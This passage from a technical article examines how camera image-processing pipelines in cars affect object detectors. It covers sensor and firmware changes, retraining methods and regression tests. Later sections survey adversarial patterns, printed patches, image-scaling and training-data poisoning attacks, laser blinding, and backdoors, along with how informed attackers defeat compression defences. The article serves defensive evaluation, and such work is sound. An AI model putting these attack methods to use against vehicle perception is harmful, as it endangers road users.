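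The processing can also change while the sensor stays the same. This is the purest case of ISP shift, a difference between the image processing in training and in use. InsideEVs reported that Tesla owners compared footage from before and after a software update, and found the older footage saturated and poor and the newer footage sharper, with more natural colours. Recorded footage may be processed differently from the detector's input, so the report is evidence only that a remote update can change a camera's images.

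*RAWild* measured how much such changes affect detection from plain RAW input. It trained detectors on three RAW datasets, then shifted the colour of the light, the exposure and the bit depth of the test images. Accuracy dropped sharply when any of the three moved away from the training conditions.

### Spotting the problem in a fleet

Fleets often contain several camera generations. Teslas with the company's Hardware 3 computer have 1.2-megapixel cameras and those with Hardware 4 have 5-megapixel ones, according to InsideEVs. *comma 1M*, a public set of one-minute driving recordings, was recorded with four generations of a driver-assistance device that owners install in their cars, and the cameras differ between generations.

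A first sign of trouble is that the same detector finds objects at different rates on different hardware. For example, it might find 30 pedestrians per hour of city driving on older cars and 24 on newer ones. The new camera may be at fault, or the owners of newer cars may drive in quieter places. Engineers can reduce this doubt by comparing only trips along the same streets at the same time of day. For a firmware update, they can compare the same cars before and after, or update a random half of the fleet first and compare the two halves. Average confidence is a poor signal because it can rise while the detector misses more people.

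Older cars stay on the road for many years after a carmaker changes a model's sensor, so the carmaker has to maintain a detector for each camera or train one that works on both. The carmaker's existing labelled recordings all come from the old sensor, and those of rare scenes, such as pedestrians in snow at night, take the longest to replace.

Comma's engineers dealt with this by adding data from each new device as it arrived. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.10.3*, the company's driving software, they gradually added recordings from the newest device to the training set of the driver-monitoring network. The stated reason was the camera's new position, but the same method would work for a new sensor or ISP.

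### Matching the new ISP to the old one

The easiest remedy is to make the new camera's images resemble the old one's, so that the detector needs no retraining. An engineer photographs a colour chart with both cameras and fits a 3 × 3 matrix that converts the new sensor's colours into the old sensor's. The new images can then go through the old white balance, colour correction and tone curve. *Semi-Supervised Raw-to-Raw Mapping* (2021) illustrates the idea by converting an iPhone's RAW image to a Samsung sensor's colours and rendering it through an ISP designed for Samsung images.

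When the new ISP is a closed chip, the engineer can search its register settings automatically, as Mosleh and colleagues did. The search could score each setting by how closely its images match the old camera's, which needs no labels. The old detector's AP on a few dozen labelled frames would be a better score, because two images can look alike and still give different detections.

Matching the new camera's images to the old camera's cannot remove every difference. Two red paints may look identical to one sensor and different to the other, and no matrix can separate colours that the new sensor has recorded as equal. Matching can also discard the new camera's extra resolution. With the same field of view, a 5-megapixel camera shows a pedestrian about twice as wide in pixels as a 1.2-megapixel one, and shrinking its images to the old size loses that detail. Matching therefore suits a firmware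 update, a small change of sensor, or the months before a team can retrain the detector.

### Varying the ISP settings during training

A team that can retrain the detector can process each RAW training image with many different ISP settings, so that the detector learns not to depend on any one of them. Molloy and colleagues tested this on Faster R-CNN with the ResNet50 feature pyramid, the type of detector that had handled blur worst in their sweep. They trained it for 30 epochs (passes through the training images) with no other augmentation, once using only the default ISP's output and once using images with strongly altered gamma, sharpening, noise filtering, contrast, saturation and local tone mapping. They did not vary hue or demosaicing.

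They then repeated the sweep for both detectors and compared their AP on small objects. The detector trained on varied settings had higher AP at every setting. The largest gain, more than 5%, came at the most extreme contrast setting, though it is unclear from the paper whether this means percentage points or a relative change. As the noise filter grew stronger and blurred the images more, both detectors began to lose accuracy at the same setting and then lost it at the same rate.

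Two features of the experiment could make the method look better than it is. Molloy and colleagues do not describe a separate set of test images, and their 580 frames show the same ten people and one car park, so both detectors may have been tested on scenes they had seen in training. The varied settings also gave one detector many more versions of each image, which alone usually helps a network trained on so little data. The result supports the method but does not show how much it would help a carmaker with a new camera.

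In *RAW-Adapter* (2025), Cui, Yang and Harada tested a similar method on RAW input. During training they randomly brightened or darkened the images, shifted the colour balance by up to 10%, or added noise and blur. They trained a RetinaNet detector on PASCALRAW's daylight photographs. Its mAP on simulated changes was as follows.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With varied RAW images |
|---|---|---|
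| Unchanged | 87.7 | 87.1 |
| Low light | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Out of focus | 38.0 | 63.4 |
| Colours of an iPhone X sensor | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Colours of a Galaxy S9 sensor | 87.5 | 86.8 |

Varied training helped most with blur, which seems to conflict with the limit that Molloy and colleagues found. Object size probably explains the difference. PASCALRAW contains only large objects, whose outlines survive some blur, while Molloy and colleagues scored small ones, which blur can remove entirely.

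In the last two rows, changing only the sensor's colours lowered the ordinary detector's score by half a point or less. Varied training therefore had almost nothing to recover, and it slightly lowered the scores. For a network that labels every pixel, the same change lowered the score from 57.6 to 48.8 on the simulated Galaxy S9 colours, and varied training brought it back to 54.7. A team that uses one camera for both detection and pixel labelling should test both.

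### Converting recordings to the new sensor

A carmaker with years of labelled RAW recordings can convert them into approximations of what the new sensor would have captured, and keep the labels. *Cross-Camera Convolutional Color Constancy* (2020) describes a conversion method that uses the calibration matrices stored with RAW files. The software estimates the colour temperature of the scene's light and blends the old sensor's matrices for that temperature. The blended matrix converts the image to CIE XYZ, a standard colour space, and the inverse of the new sensor's matrix converts it from there to the new sensor's colours.

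Networks can also learn the conversion, and some do so without photographs of the same scenes from both sensors. Cui and colleagues used such a network to produce the iPhone X and Galaxy S9 colours for their test. For *Improved Mapping Between Illuminations and Sensors for RAW Images* (2025), Punnappurath, Zhao and colleagues photographed 18 scenes with four cameras under 390 kinds of light, using a lightbox with an adjustable spectrum. Their small network converted images between sensors and lights better than competing methods. This result concerns colour, and the near-zero losses in the table above suggest that colour alone may matter little for detecting large objects in daylight.

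Software can add noise or blur to a clean, sharp recording to imitate a worse sensor, but it cannot recover detail that an older, noisier sensor never captured. Old recordings are therefore least useful when the new camera is much better, particularly for detecting distant pedestrians.

Other work converts data for a whole new camera set-up. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) transforms entire datasets for a car with differently placed cameras. It uses neural rendering, which builds a 3D model of a scene from recorded images and draws it from new positions. The transformed data improved every 3D detector tested. *Sensor2Sensor* (2026) turns ordinary dashcam video into the kind of camera and lidar data a self-driving car records. Its model generates much of that data, so it could help supply training examples of rare events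 such as crashes, but generated images cannot replace real frames when a team tests a new sensor.

### RAWild, a module for any sensor

The *RAWild* module, published in May 2026, adapts to each sensor by correcting every image in two steps before it reaches an ordinary detector.

It first applies one brightness curve per colour to the whole image. This is a Bézier curve, a smooth curve shaped by a few control points. With two adjustable points, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, it would be

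output = 3(1 − t)²t × p<sub>1</sub> + 3(1 − t)t² × p<sub>2</sub> + t³

where t is the RAW value between 0 and 1. Points at ⅓ and ⅔ leave every value unchanged. Raising them to 0.8 and 0.95 turns 0.1 into 0.22 and 0.5 into 0.78, which brightens the shadows. Black always stays black and white stays white.

The module then corrects colours locally. It divides the image into cells of 16 × 16 pixels and stores a 3 × 3 colour matrix for each of eight brightness levels in every cell. Each pixel uses a blend of the matrices nearest to it in position and brightness, so a headlamp and the dark bumper beside it can receive different corrections. The matrices can multiply a colour by between 0.37 and 2.72 but can mix in at most 5% of another colour. These limits stop the module from producing severely distorted images early in training.

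A small network predicts the curves and matrices from the image and a 64-number summary of each colour's brightness distribution. The same network therefore predicts different corrections for sensors with different exposures or bit depths.

The researchers trained and tested the module on mixtures of sensors. They combined PASCALRAW with LOD's dark photographs and used MultiRAW, which has images from four devices. For three further tests, they altered existing datasets to imitate other cameras. The scores are AP50. Dr.RAW is another module that adapts detectors pretrained on ordinary images.

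| Training and test images | Plain RAW | RAW-Adapter | Dr.RAW | Dark-ISP | RAWild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCALRAW and LOD | 60.6 | 65.4 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 68.7 |
| MultiRAW | 25.4 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 35.3 |
| PASCALRAW, simulated sensors | 89.2 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| LOD, simulated sensors | 53.1 | 58.7 | 59.2 | 58.4 | 66.5 |
| RAOD driving, simulated sensors | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.3 | 37.0 | 42.9 |

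RAWild led by 9.3 points on MultiRAW, the most varied real set, but by only 1.1 points when a correct box needed 75% overlap. On the driving images, it led Dr.RAW by 0.6 points at 50% overlap and 4.0 at 75%. On the original driving images from a single sensor, it scored 55.4 with a ResNet-50 network, compared with 47.2 for the best rival and 41.8 for a default ISP. With a transformer network, the scores were 51.9, 50.4 and 48.9, so much of RAWild's advantage depends on the detector used with it.

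These tests show that one network can learn from several sensors at once, but not how well it performs on a sensor missing from its training data, which is what a carmaker faces when it switches to a new camera. The researchers kept MultiRAW's original split, in which one phone, the OnePlus 5T, appeared only in the test images, but they did not report its score separately.

The simulated sensors also leave out the new sensor's noise, which matters most at night, though a team could add it with a standard noise model. The researchers used the measured colour filters of 28 real cameras and varied the light's colour temperature from 2,500 to 20,000 kelvin, the exposure from an eighth to eight times the original, and the bit depth from 10 to 16.

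The module adds 3.5 milliseconds to plain RAW detection on a data-centre processor. Mixing data also takes care. MultiRAW reports that the labels for one phone's images were shifted away from the objects and had to be realigned before training.

### Does RAW input make the problem worse?

An ISP hides many differences between sensors. White balance and colour correction convert each sensor's colours to a common standard, and tone mapping puts 10-bit and 24-bit readings on the same 8-bit scale. A RAW detector lacks this protection, and according to *RAWild*, cameras differ much more in RAW than in sRGB. However, a RAW detector does not depend on a supplier's ISP settings, so an ISP firmware update cannot affect it unless the sensor chip does some of the processing.

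Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UniISP*, tested a RAW detector on a real camera it had not been trained on. Their module, developed at the carmaker Li Auto, produces a picture for people and passes features from the RAW data to the detector. They trained it on NOD's Sony night photographs and tested it on the Nikon ones, where it scored 32.1. It scored 38.4 when they trained it on Nikon images, and even plain RAW input scored 34.2 with Nikon training images.

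Changing the camera therefore lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, far more than the half-point drop in the *RAW-Adapter* test. That test changed only the colours of large objects in daylight, while the night test changed the whole camera, including its noise. The Sony set is also smaller, with 3,200 images against 4,000, which may explain part of the loss.

Neither test settles the question, because neither includes an sRGB detector moved between the same cameras. Researchers could settle it on NOD by training a RAW detector and an sRGB detector for each camera, then testing all four on both cameras. Until then, a sensible compromise is for the carmaker to run a short, fixed conversion in its own software. It would subtract the sensor's black level, divide by its maximum value, then apply white balance, a calibrated colour matrix and a gamma curve. This removes most differences in scale and colour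 without depending on a supplier's hidden settings. Differences in noise remain, so the detector still needs training images from both sensors.

### A regression test for ISP updates

A regression test checks that a new version has not broken something that used to work. For an ISP, this test needs a permanent archive of labelled RAW recordings from every camera version in the fleet, including footage from night, rain and tunnels. The archive should hold sequences instead of single frames, because many ISPs use earlier frames to set white balance or reduce noise.

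Before each release, the team plays the recordings through the old and new firmware on the real chip and compares the pixels. If the pixels are identical, the detector's results will be too. Otherwise, the team runs the released detector on both sets of images and records which labelled objects it finds in each. The counts below are an invented example with 2,000 different pedestrians.

| | Found with new ISP | Missed with new ISP |
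|---|---|---|
| **Found with old ISP** | 1,600 | 60 |
| **Missed with old ISP** | 30 | 310 |

Recall falls from 83.0% to 81.5%, and the drop is almost certainly real. Both versions processed the same pedestrians, so only the 90 whose result changed matter. If the update made no difference, about 45 of them would be pedestrians the detector used to find and now misses, with a standard deviation of about 5. The actual number is 60, three standard deviations higher. The same 1.5-point drop between two separate samples of 2,000 pedestrians could easily be chance. The team should look at the 60 pedestrians the detector now misses, and repeat the count for distant objects and for the colours of traffic lights.

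Unlabelled recordings can extend the test with little manual checking. The team runs both versions on thousands of hours of driving, and people check only the frames where the detector's boxes differ. This finds rare failures that a labelled archive may not contain.

Small losses can also build up unnoticed. If each of ten updates lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, every update may stay within a half-point limit while the detector loses 3 points overall. The team should therefore compare each update with a fixed reference version as well as with the last release.

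Recordings cannot be used to test changes to automatic exposure, because the exposure of a recorded frame is already fixed. The team can instead mount two cameras side by side, one running each version, and swap them halfway through the test, as Onzon and colleagues did. An update that passes can go to a small share of cars first, with the old firmware kept ready in case the number of detections falls.

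## Whether the pipeline amplifies or suppresses errors and attacks

A new ISP version can pass its regression test and still treat small disturbances differently from the old one. These disturbances include sensor noise, stray light from a headlamp, and adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a scene or image designed to make a network make a mistake. The same arithmetic covers all of them, because a stage applies one formula to every change in its input, whatever the cause.

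### The gain of a stage

The gain of a stage is the change in its output divided by the small input change that caused it. A gain of 2 doubles a disturbance, a gain of 0.5 halves it, and a gain of 0 removes it.

For a gamma curve with an exponent of 0.45, the gain is the slope of the curve:

gain = 0.45 × input<sup>−0.55</sup>

With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the curve's gain is 5.7 at 0.01 and 0.5 at 0.8. The gain falls to 1 at about 0.23, so the curve enlarges disturbances in darker areas and shrinks them in brighter ones. A change of 0.002 becomes about three output levels at 0.01 and a quarter of a level at 0.8.

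When a stage mixes several pixels, its gain also depends on how the disturbance varies across them. For example, averaging four readings halves independent noise (a gain of 0.5), leaves a uniform brightening unchanged (a gain of 1), and cancels a pattern that raises two readings and lowers the other two by the same amount (a gain of 0).

Sharpening amplifies fine detail more than broad changes in brightness. The unsharp mask from the earlier example multiplies each pixel by 1.5 and subtracts a quarter of each neighbour's value. This leaves the size of a uniform brightness change the same, but amplifies independent noise by a factor of 1.54 and the finest possible stripes by a factor of 2.

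Rounding can suppress or amplify a small change, depending on the pixel's value. A change of a quarter of a level disappears in about three out of four pixels and becomes a whole level in the rest. Clipping removes any change above the limit, including the difference between a red lamp and a yellow one if both exceed the limit in every color channel.

### One disturbance, several stages

As long as a disturbance stays small, its total gain is the product of the stages' gains. In this simplified pipeline, the sensor averages each block of 2 × 2 pixels into one, then the ISP applies the gamma curve, sharpens along each row and rounds to 8 bits. The table shows four disturbances, each of size 0.002 at the sensor. The gains are for a dark area (brightness 0.01), and the last two columns give the final size before rounding in that area and in a bright one (0.8).

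| Disturbance | Averaging | Gamma | Sharpening | Total gain | Levels, dark area | Levels, bright area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.5 | 5.7 | 1.54 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Even brightening | 1 | 5.7 | 1 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Stripes two pixels wide | 1 | 5.7 | 2 | 11.3 | 5.8 | 0.5 |
| Stripes one pixel wide | 0 | 5.7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wider stripes reach almost six levels in the dark area, while the narrow ones disappear in the first step. In the bright area, no disturbance exceeds about half a level, so rounding removes much of the remaining disturbance.

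The wider stripes survive averaging only if they line up with the blocks. If they shift sideways by one pixel, every block contains equal amounts of bright and dark, so averaging removes the stripes. A printed pattern on a moving car cannot stay lined up with the camera's pixels, but someone who can alter the image data directly can place a pattern exactly.

A high gain does no harm by itself if it amplifies contrast and noise equally, as the tone curves do. A stage does harm when it weakens the object relative to the disturbance, such as when a noise filter removes a faint pedestrian but leaves a broad patch of glare.

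Some stages also spread a disturbance across the frame. White balance and tone mapping often take their settings from statistics of the whole image, so a strong lamp in one corner can make a pedestrian in another look darker. An estimate that only multiplies each stage's gain around one pixel leaves out this effect.

Engineers can measure the gains of a closed chip, even though they cannot calculate them. They run the same RAW frame through the ISP twice, once with a small known change, and divide the difference between the outputs by that change. They have to repeat this at several brightness levels and with several patterns, because the gain for random noise is a poor guide to the gain for stripes. Kühr and colleagues built an open-source test rig for comparisons like this from a Raspberry Pi and a camera that together cost about $70. It saves the images before and after the ISP from a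 single exposure, compares images pixel by pixel and runs a detector on them. The results apply to that camera's ISP, so a carmaker would need the same set-up around its own chip.

### Why a designed pattern does more damage than noise

A detector adds up evidence from many pixels, which protects it against random noise but not against a pattern designed to mislead it. Suppose one unit in a network adds 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1. Independent noise of one level per pixel changes the sum by about 100, because most of the errors cancel. If an attacker instead raises every pixel weighted +1 by one level and lowers every pixel weighted −1 by one level, the sum changes by 10,000.

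*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, credits this explanation to Goodfellow and illustrates it with a small classifier whose probability for one class rises from 12% to 82% when each input value changes by 0.5. Other researchers blame gaps in the training data, and researchers have not agreed on one cause.

The survey distinguishes digital attacks, where the attacker edits the image's pixels, from physical attacks, where the attacker changes something in the scene. Physical attacks are harder to carry out because lighting, distance and the camera all alter the pattern before it reaches the network. But they are a more realistic threat to a car because the attacker doesn't need access to its computer. Most research has dealt with digital attacks.

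### A pattern that fools one camera and not another

Researchers long assumed that the camera leaves an attack pattern intact. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) tested that assumption with two hardware ISPs, Arm's Mali-C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, and two software ones. One software ISP only demosaiced the image, and the other also applied a bilateral filter.

The researchers showed 1,000 ImageNet photographs on a monitor and recorded them with a camera on a tripod. They added a pattern to each RAW image, ran the result through all four ISPs and passed the outputs to the same ResNet-101 classifier. They had fine-tuned the classifier on ISP output so that unfamiliar processing alone would not cause errors. To design patterns for the closed chips, they used neural networks that imitate the chips, like those engineers use to tune an ISP.

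The table shows how often, in percent, a pattern designed for one ISP (row) fooled the classifier behind each ISP (column). On the ISP it was designed for, a pattern counted as successful only if the classifier chose the wrong class the researchers had picked in advance, while on the others any wrong class counted.

| Designed for | Myriad 2 | Mali-C71 | Demosaicing and filter | Demosaicing only |
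|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5 | 28.4 | 31.3 | 39.7 |
| Mali-C71 | 34.3 | 94.4 | 14.5 | 18.7 |
| Demosaicing and filter | 29.8 | 18.9 | 97.3 | 94.3 |
| Demosaicing only | 25.2 | 23.3 | 40.4 | 98.2 |

Most patterns lost most of their effect behind a different ISP. In the two software pipelines, patterns designed without the bilateral filter succeeded 98.2% of the time when it was absent but only 40.4% of the time when it was present. The filter suppressed almost none of the patterns designed to survive it, and these still worked 94.3% of the time without it.

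In a second experiment, the researchers also required each pattern to leave the results from the other ISPs unchanged. The patterns still fooled the classifier in 92.2% of cases when they targeted the Myriad 2 and 93.8% when they targeted the Mali-C71. They fooled it in fewer than 5% of cases with the other hardware ISP and in none with the software ISPs. In one example, the Mali-C71 suppressed a pattern in the black areas of the picture, but the Myriad 2 did not.

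In a fleet with two camera generations, one car could misread an image that another car with the same network reads correctly. Replaying the recording through a software ISP may not reproduce the failure, so attack tests need to use the same chip as the car.

An attack can also target cameras with a particular lens. Phan and colleagues paired the same Mali-C71 image processor with two different lenses and fooled the classifier about 90% of the time through the targeted lens, but less than 10% of the time through the other. They altered the picture on the monitor, so the pattern passed through the whole camera.

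The conditions in these experiments were very different from those of an attack on the road. The network only classified the main object in a 224 × 224 pixel image and did not have to locate it. The researchers had full knowledge of the classifier and could change the entire image. In the ISP experiments, they also added the pattern after the sensor had recorded the image, which would require access to the data between the sensor and the ISP. Kühr and colleagues rate an attack on that connection as low risk because it needs special equipment, several experts and access within 10 centimetres.

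### Printed patches and six real cameras

The closest published test on a detector is in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, presented by Wei, Wang and colleagues in 2024. They used six consumer cameras and phones to photograph a person carrying a printed patch, with a second person without a patch nearby for comparison. An attack succeeded if the detector, YOLOv5, missed the person with the patch.

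The table gives the success rate in percent for an earlier patch from other researchers and for two patches by Wei and colleagues.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| New patch, ISP ignored | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| New patch, ISP considered | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 |

The earlier patch worked on one camera and failed on another, as the classifier results would suggest. A patch designed for a range of ISP settings worked on all six. Allowing for the ISP raised the average by 26 points, from 70 to 96. The larger increase, from 18 to 70, had other causes. Each figure is based on 20 photographs, so one photograph changes it by 5 points, and the differences between cameras in the last row are not meaningful.

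Wei and colleagues describe the ISP as a natural defender that weakens attacks, but an ISP that weakens one patch does not necessarily weaken others. In simulation, they ran nine patches, one of them random noise, through four ISP settings, and the success rate was higher than on the original images in 35 of the 36 cases. Part of the increase is unrelated to attacks, because the processing also made the detector miss more people who carried the random patch (8.5 to 14.9%, up from 7.3%). But the success rate of the earlier patch rose more, from 19.7% to as much as 38.3%.

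Retraining worked much better. When the researchers trained the detector on images with their patches, the attacks succeeded in at most 10.8% of photographs, and AP on ordinary images fell by no more than a point. But the retrained detector scored 92 to 96 on people with a patch and only 84 to 85 on people without one. It had probably learned to treat the patch as a sign of a person, in which case a patch on a wall could produce a false pedestrian. The researchers also did not design a new patch to fool the retrained detector, which a real attacker would do.

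### Patterns that appear only after scaling

Most networks accept only small images of a fixed size, so the pipeline shrinks the image before detection. This step allows a different kind of attack, in which an attacker prepares a picture that looks like one thing at full size and becomes a different picture when software shrinks it. Xiao and colleagues first demonstrated this on widely used deep-learning software, according to *Decamouflage* (2020), which presents a method for detecting such images.

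*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that these attacks are possible because many scaling methods do not treat all pixels equally. Shrinking a frame from 3,848 to 640 pixels wide reduces each block of about 6 × 6 = 36 pixels to one. The simplest method keeps one of the 36 and ignores the rest, so its gain is 1 for that pixel and 0 for the others. Fewer than 3% of the pixels therefore determine the small image, while a person looking at the full-size frame mainly sees the rest.

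The same fault causes ordinary errors. A distant pole 3 pixels wide falls between the sampled columns about half the time, so it can appear and disappear in the detector's input as the car moves.

Area scaling removes both problems by averaging all 36 pixels. Each pixel then has a gain of 1/36, so changing one pixel from black to white moves the result by only 7 levels. Faint objects still lose contrast when the average includes the road around them, but they no longer vanish by chance. A team should find out which scaling method its ISP uses, since the scaler may be a fixed circuit.

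Image-scaling attacks need no knowledge of the detector or its training, because the shrunken image can show exactly what the attacker chose. On the road, however, the attacker would have to line up a pattern with individual pixels through a lens and a demosaicing stage. Of the three scaling attacks that Kühr and colleagues reviewed, two start inside the car's software, and the third starts in the scene but has a range of less than a metre. Someone who already controls the image data inside the car has simpler ways to mislead a detector.

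Training data is the more plausible target. An attacker can hide altered images in a training set so that the alteration appears only after the images are shrunk, when no one is checking them. A team that buys or downloads images can guard against this by showing annotators the shrunken version alongside the original.

### Compression as a defence

Researchers hoped that lossy compression would remove attacks, because it discards small changes. Whether it does depends on the pattern of the changes. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel in an 8 × 8 block by two levels. If the changes look like random noise, they change each of the block's 64 coefficients by about 2, and a quantisation step of 16 usually rounds them away. If they brighten the block evenly, they add 16 to the coefficient for the average and survive the rounding. An attacker who knows about the compression can choose patterns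 closer to an even brightening.

The same step size can also erase real objects. The faint night-time pedestrian in the compression example vanished at a step of 32, so a setting strong enough to stop a larger attack would erase that pedestrian too.

*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) reports that in early tests, JPEG compression made classifiers harder to fool even at a quality of 75, which removes little that a person would notice. Shin and Song then replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation, so that an attacker could calculate image changes that would still fool the classifier after compression. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that this bypassed the defence entirely.

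*Keep It Real* measured how much more effective attacks become when they account for JPEG compression used as a defence. With JPEG in place and no attack, the model's accuracy was 70%. An attack that ignored the defence reduced accuracy only to 66%, while two that accounted for it reduced accuracy to 9% and 5%. When stronger changes were allowed, accuracy was 49% under the uninformed attack and almost zero under the best-informed one.

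Results were less severe in *DRIFT* (2026), which used a patch in the scene to attack models that control a robot from camera images. JPEG compression at a quality of 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, but the rate rose to 28.7% when the attack accounted for the compression. With JPEG on and no attack, the robot still completed most of its tasks. Compression therefore weakened the attack without stopping it, which has some value when the defence has almost no downside.

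JPEG compression has protected detectors from attacks less than it has protected classifiers. Wei and colleagues found that compression lowered the success rate of their strongest printed patch only from 96% to 93%, and raised that of a weaker patch from 70% to 91%. Patches are large and have strong contrast, and compression preserves such features.

*BadDet+* (2026) studied detectors with a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker plants during training and triggers with a particular pattern. Compressing the input of two detectors at several quality settings weakened the backdoor only modestly, mostly at settings that had already lowered the detectors' scores on ordinary images.

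Compression can also make an attack easier if the attacker alters the decoded image instead of the original. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) examines this case. The decoded image has already lost detail, and the attacker's pattern does not have to survive compression. This applies to a car that sends compressed video to a server, if someone can change the images on arrival.

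Rounding to fewer bits is a related defence. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) lists it as a known method, alongside JPEG and several kinds of smoothing. At 4 bits, neighbouring output values are 17 levels apart, so a change of two levels disappears in 88% of pixels and becomes a jump of 17 levels in the other 12%. Rounding also reduces detection accuracy considerably. The fixed detector that Fatima and colleagues tested lost about 7 points of AP50 when they went from 8 bits to 4.

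According to the same work, ordinary noise filters also have a weakness as a defence, because any part of the pattern they leave behind can grow again in the later layers of the network. A filter that removes 90% of a pattern may therefore remove less than 90% of the damage, so picture quality after filtering is a poor measure of safety.

### Converting images back to RAW and processing them again

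A more elaborate defence uses ISPs to clean an image that already contains an adversarial pattern. *All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) trains a network to convert an ordinary image into the RAW image that a camera might have recorded. Two ISPs each convert that RAW image back into an ordinary one, and the final result is a weighted average of their outputs. A neural-network ISP, weighted 70%, removes most of the pattern, and a conventional software ISP, weighted 30%, restores fine detail.

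The idea is that a RAW image from a real sensor can take only certain forms, with one colour per pixel and noise that depends on brightness. An attack pattern does not fit these forms, so converting the image to RAW tends to leave it out. The training data was 20,000 pairs of RAW and finished street images, none of them attacked.

They tested it on Faster R-CNN with a public set of photographs and on a ResNet-101 classifier with ImageNet. The table shows scores under attacks that change each pixel by up to 4 levels out of 255. The last column shows scores under a separate attack designed to get past this type of defence.

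| Defence | Detection, general attack | Detection, attack made for detectors | Classification, general attack | Classification, attack made to beat defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 33.5 | 25.1 | 21.7 | 0.08 |
| Smoothing (total variation) | 44.4 | 33.2 | 44.4 | 6.4 |
| Pixel deflection | 47.2 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 1.9 |
| Conversion to RAW and back | 60.2 | 54.1 | 66.2 | 38.9 |

Across all the detection tests, the RAW method scored 54 to 67, while JPEG scored 25 to 39. An informed attacker also reduced the RAW method's accuracy much less than the other methods' accuracy, but the remaining 38.9% is about half of what this type of classifier usually achieves (76% in Phan and colleagues' tests). Zhang and colleagues had to modify their method slightly for the informed attack, and they did not run one on the detector, which is the case that matters for a car. The comparison also omits results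 for images without an attack, so it does not show how much the defence lowers scores in normal driving.

Two further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers trained the system on artificial RAW images instead of real ones, classification accuracy under the general attack fell from 66.2% to 47.3%. When they converted the image back only to the gamma stage, late in the ISP, instead of all the way to RAW, accuracy under a simple one-step attack fell from 57.3% to 44.4%.

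The defence is poorly suited to cars for other reasons too. It counters changes made to a finished image, but these don't affect the RAW image, which a car's camera already has. A sticker on a road sign is part of the scene, so it appears in the RAW image just as the sign does. Kühr and colleagues also list the method as a possible defence against printed patterns, but the published tests used only digital ones. The method also contains a large neural ISP, and Zhang and colleagues themselves describe other networks of this kind as too slow for live use.

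### HDR against blinding lights

An attacker can point a strong light at a camera without knowing anything about its ISP or detector. The light drives pixels to their maximum value, where they no longer respond to changes in brightness, so every object in that area disappears from the data. No later stage can recover those objects, so the defence has to be in the sensor.

Kühr and colleagues tested the camera's HDR mode as a defence with their Raspberry Pi rig. They placed a stop sign 10 metres from the camera and a commercial laser rangefinder directly below it, aimed at the lens. Without the laser, the detector found the sign with a confidence above 0.99. With the laser on, it missed the sign at normal exposure but found it in HDR mode with a confidence of 0.99. The laser saturated the red channel around the sign, and the HDR image kept more green and blue there, which may be why the detector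 found the sign again.

HDR did not correct every error. With the laser on, the detector also mistook a building for a train, with a confidence of 0.99 in the normal image and 0.97 in the HDR image. The test covered one scene and one weak laser, and the camera was not an automotive model.

An attacker who knows about the HDR mode can use a brighter light. A sensor that covers 120 dB takes about 250 times as much light to saturate as one that covers 72 dB, if both record shadows equally well, so the attacker needs about 250 times the power. Light scattered inside the lens, which limits any HDR camera, reduces this advantage. HDR makes a camera harder to blind, but nobody has shown by how much for a real car. Most cars that drive in tunnels and low sun need an HDR sensor anyway, so this protection adds no expense.

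### How little research concerns the ISP

The 2024 review by Kühr and colleagues covers 77 papers, 42 on security and 35 on robustness to ordinary faults. Only five of the security papers concern the ISP. Four present attacks and one, by Zhang and colleagues, presents a defence. Many of the robustness papers, by contrast, are about tuning or replacing the ISP. Engineers have therefore studied in detail how ISP settings affect ordinary accuracy, but have done little work on how they affect an attacker's chances of success.

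The reviewers rated every attack with ISO 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. They scored each attack's impact and feasibility from 1 to 4, multiplied the two scores and converted the product to a risk level from 1 to 5, where 3 is medium. The table gives the number of attacks in each category.

| Where the attack takes effect | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | 6 | 3 | 5 |
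| Lens and sensor | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| ISP | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Detection and driving software | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In this rating, all four ISP attacks (the camera-specific patterns and the three scaling attacks) have a major impact but only medium risk, because they require expert skills and either a very short distance or earlier access to the car's software. Several high-risk attacks are much simpler, such as blinding the camera or shining a laser beam at an object, which both need only standard equipment and little expertise. Some sensor attacks use flickering light to draw stripes across the image, as LED lamps can do by accident.

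A carmaker with a limited security budget should therefore start by defending against bright and flickering lights. But the ISP's medium rating is weak evidence of safety, because it rests on four papers, and the reviewers attribute the absence of high ratings to that small number. They also found no work on attacks that exploit the colour filter array, even though carmakers use filter patterns that other industries do not.

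As of late 2026, there appears to be no published test of attacks on a road-object detector behind a real automotive ISP. The tests with real automotive chips used classifiers, and the patch tests used a real detector but not automotive cameras. Combining the two would take little new equipment. A laboratory could place printed patches in front of an automotive camera, record the RAW frames, process them with several ISP settings and count how often the detector misses the person or sign at each distance.

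### ISPs that contain a neural network

The newest risk comes from replacing conventional ISP stages with neural networks, because a trained network can contain a hidden instruction to blur a pedestrian away. A conventional stage such as a bilateral filter can also blur a pedestrian away, but it cannot contain such an instruction.

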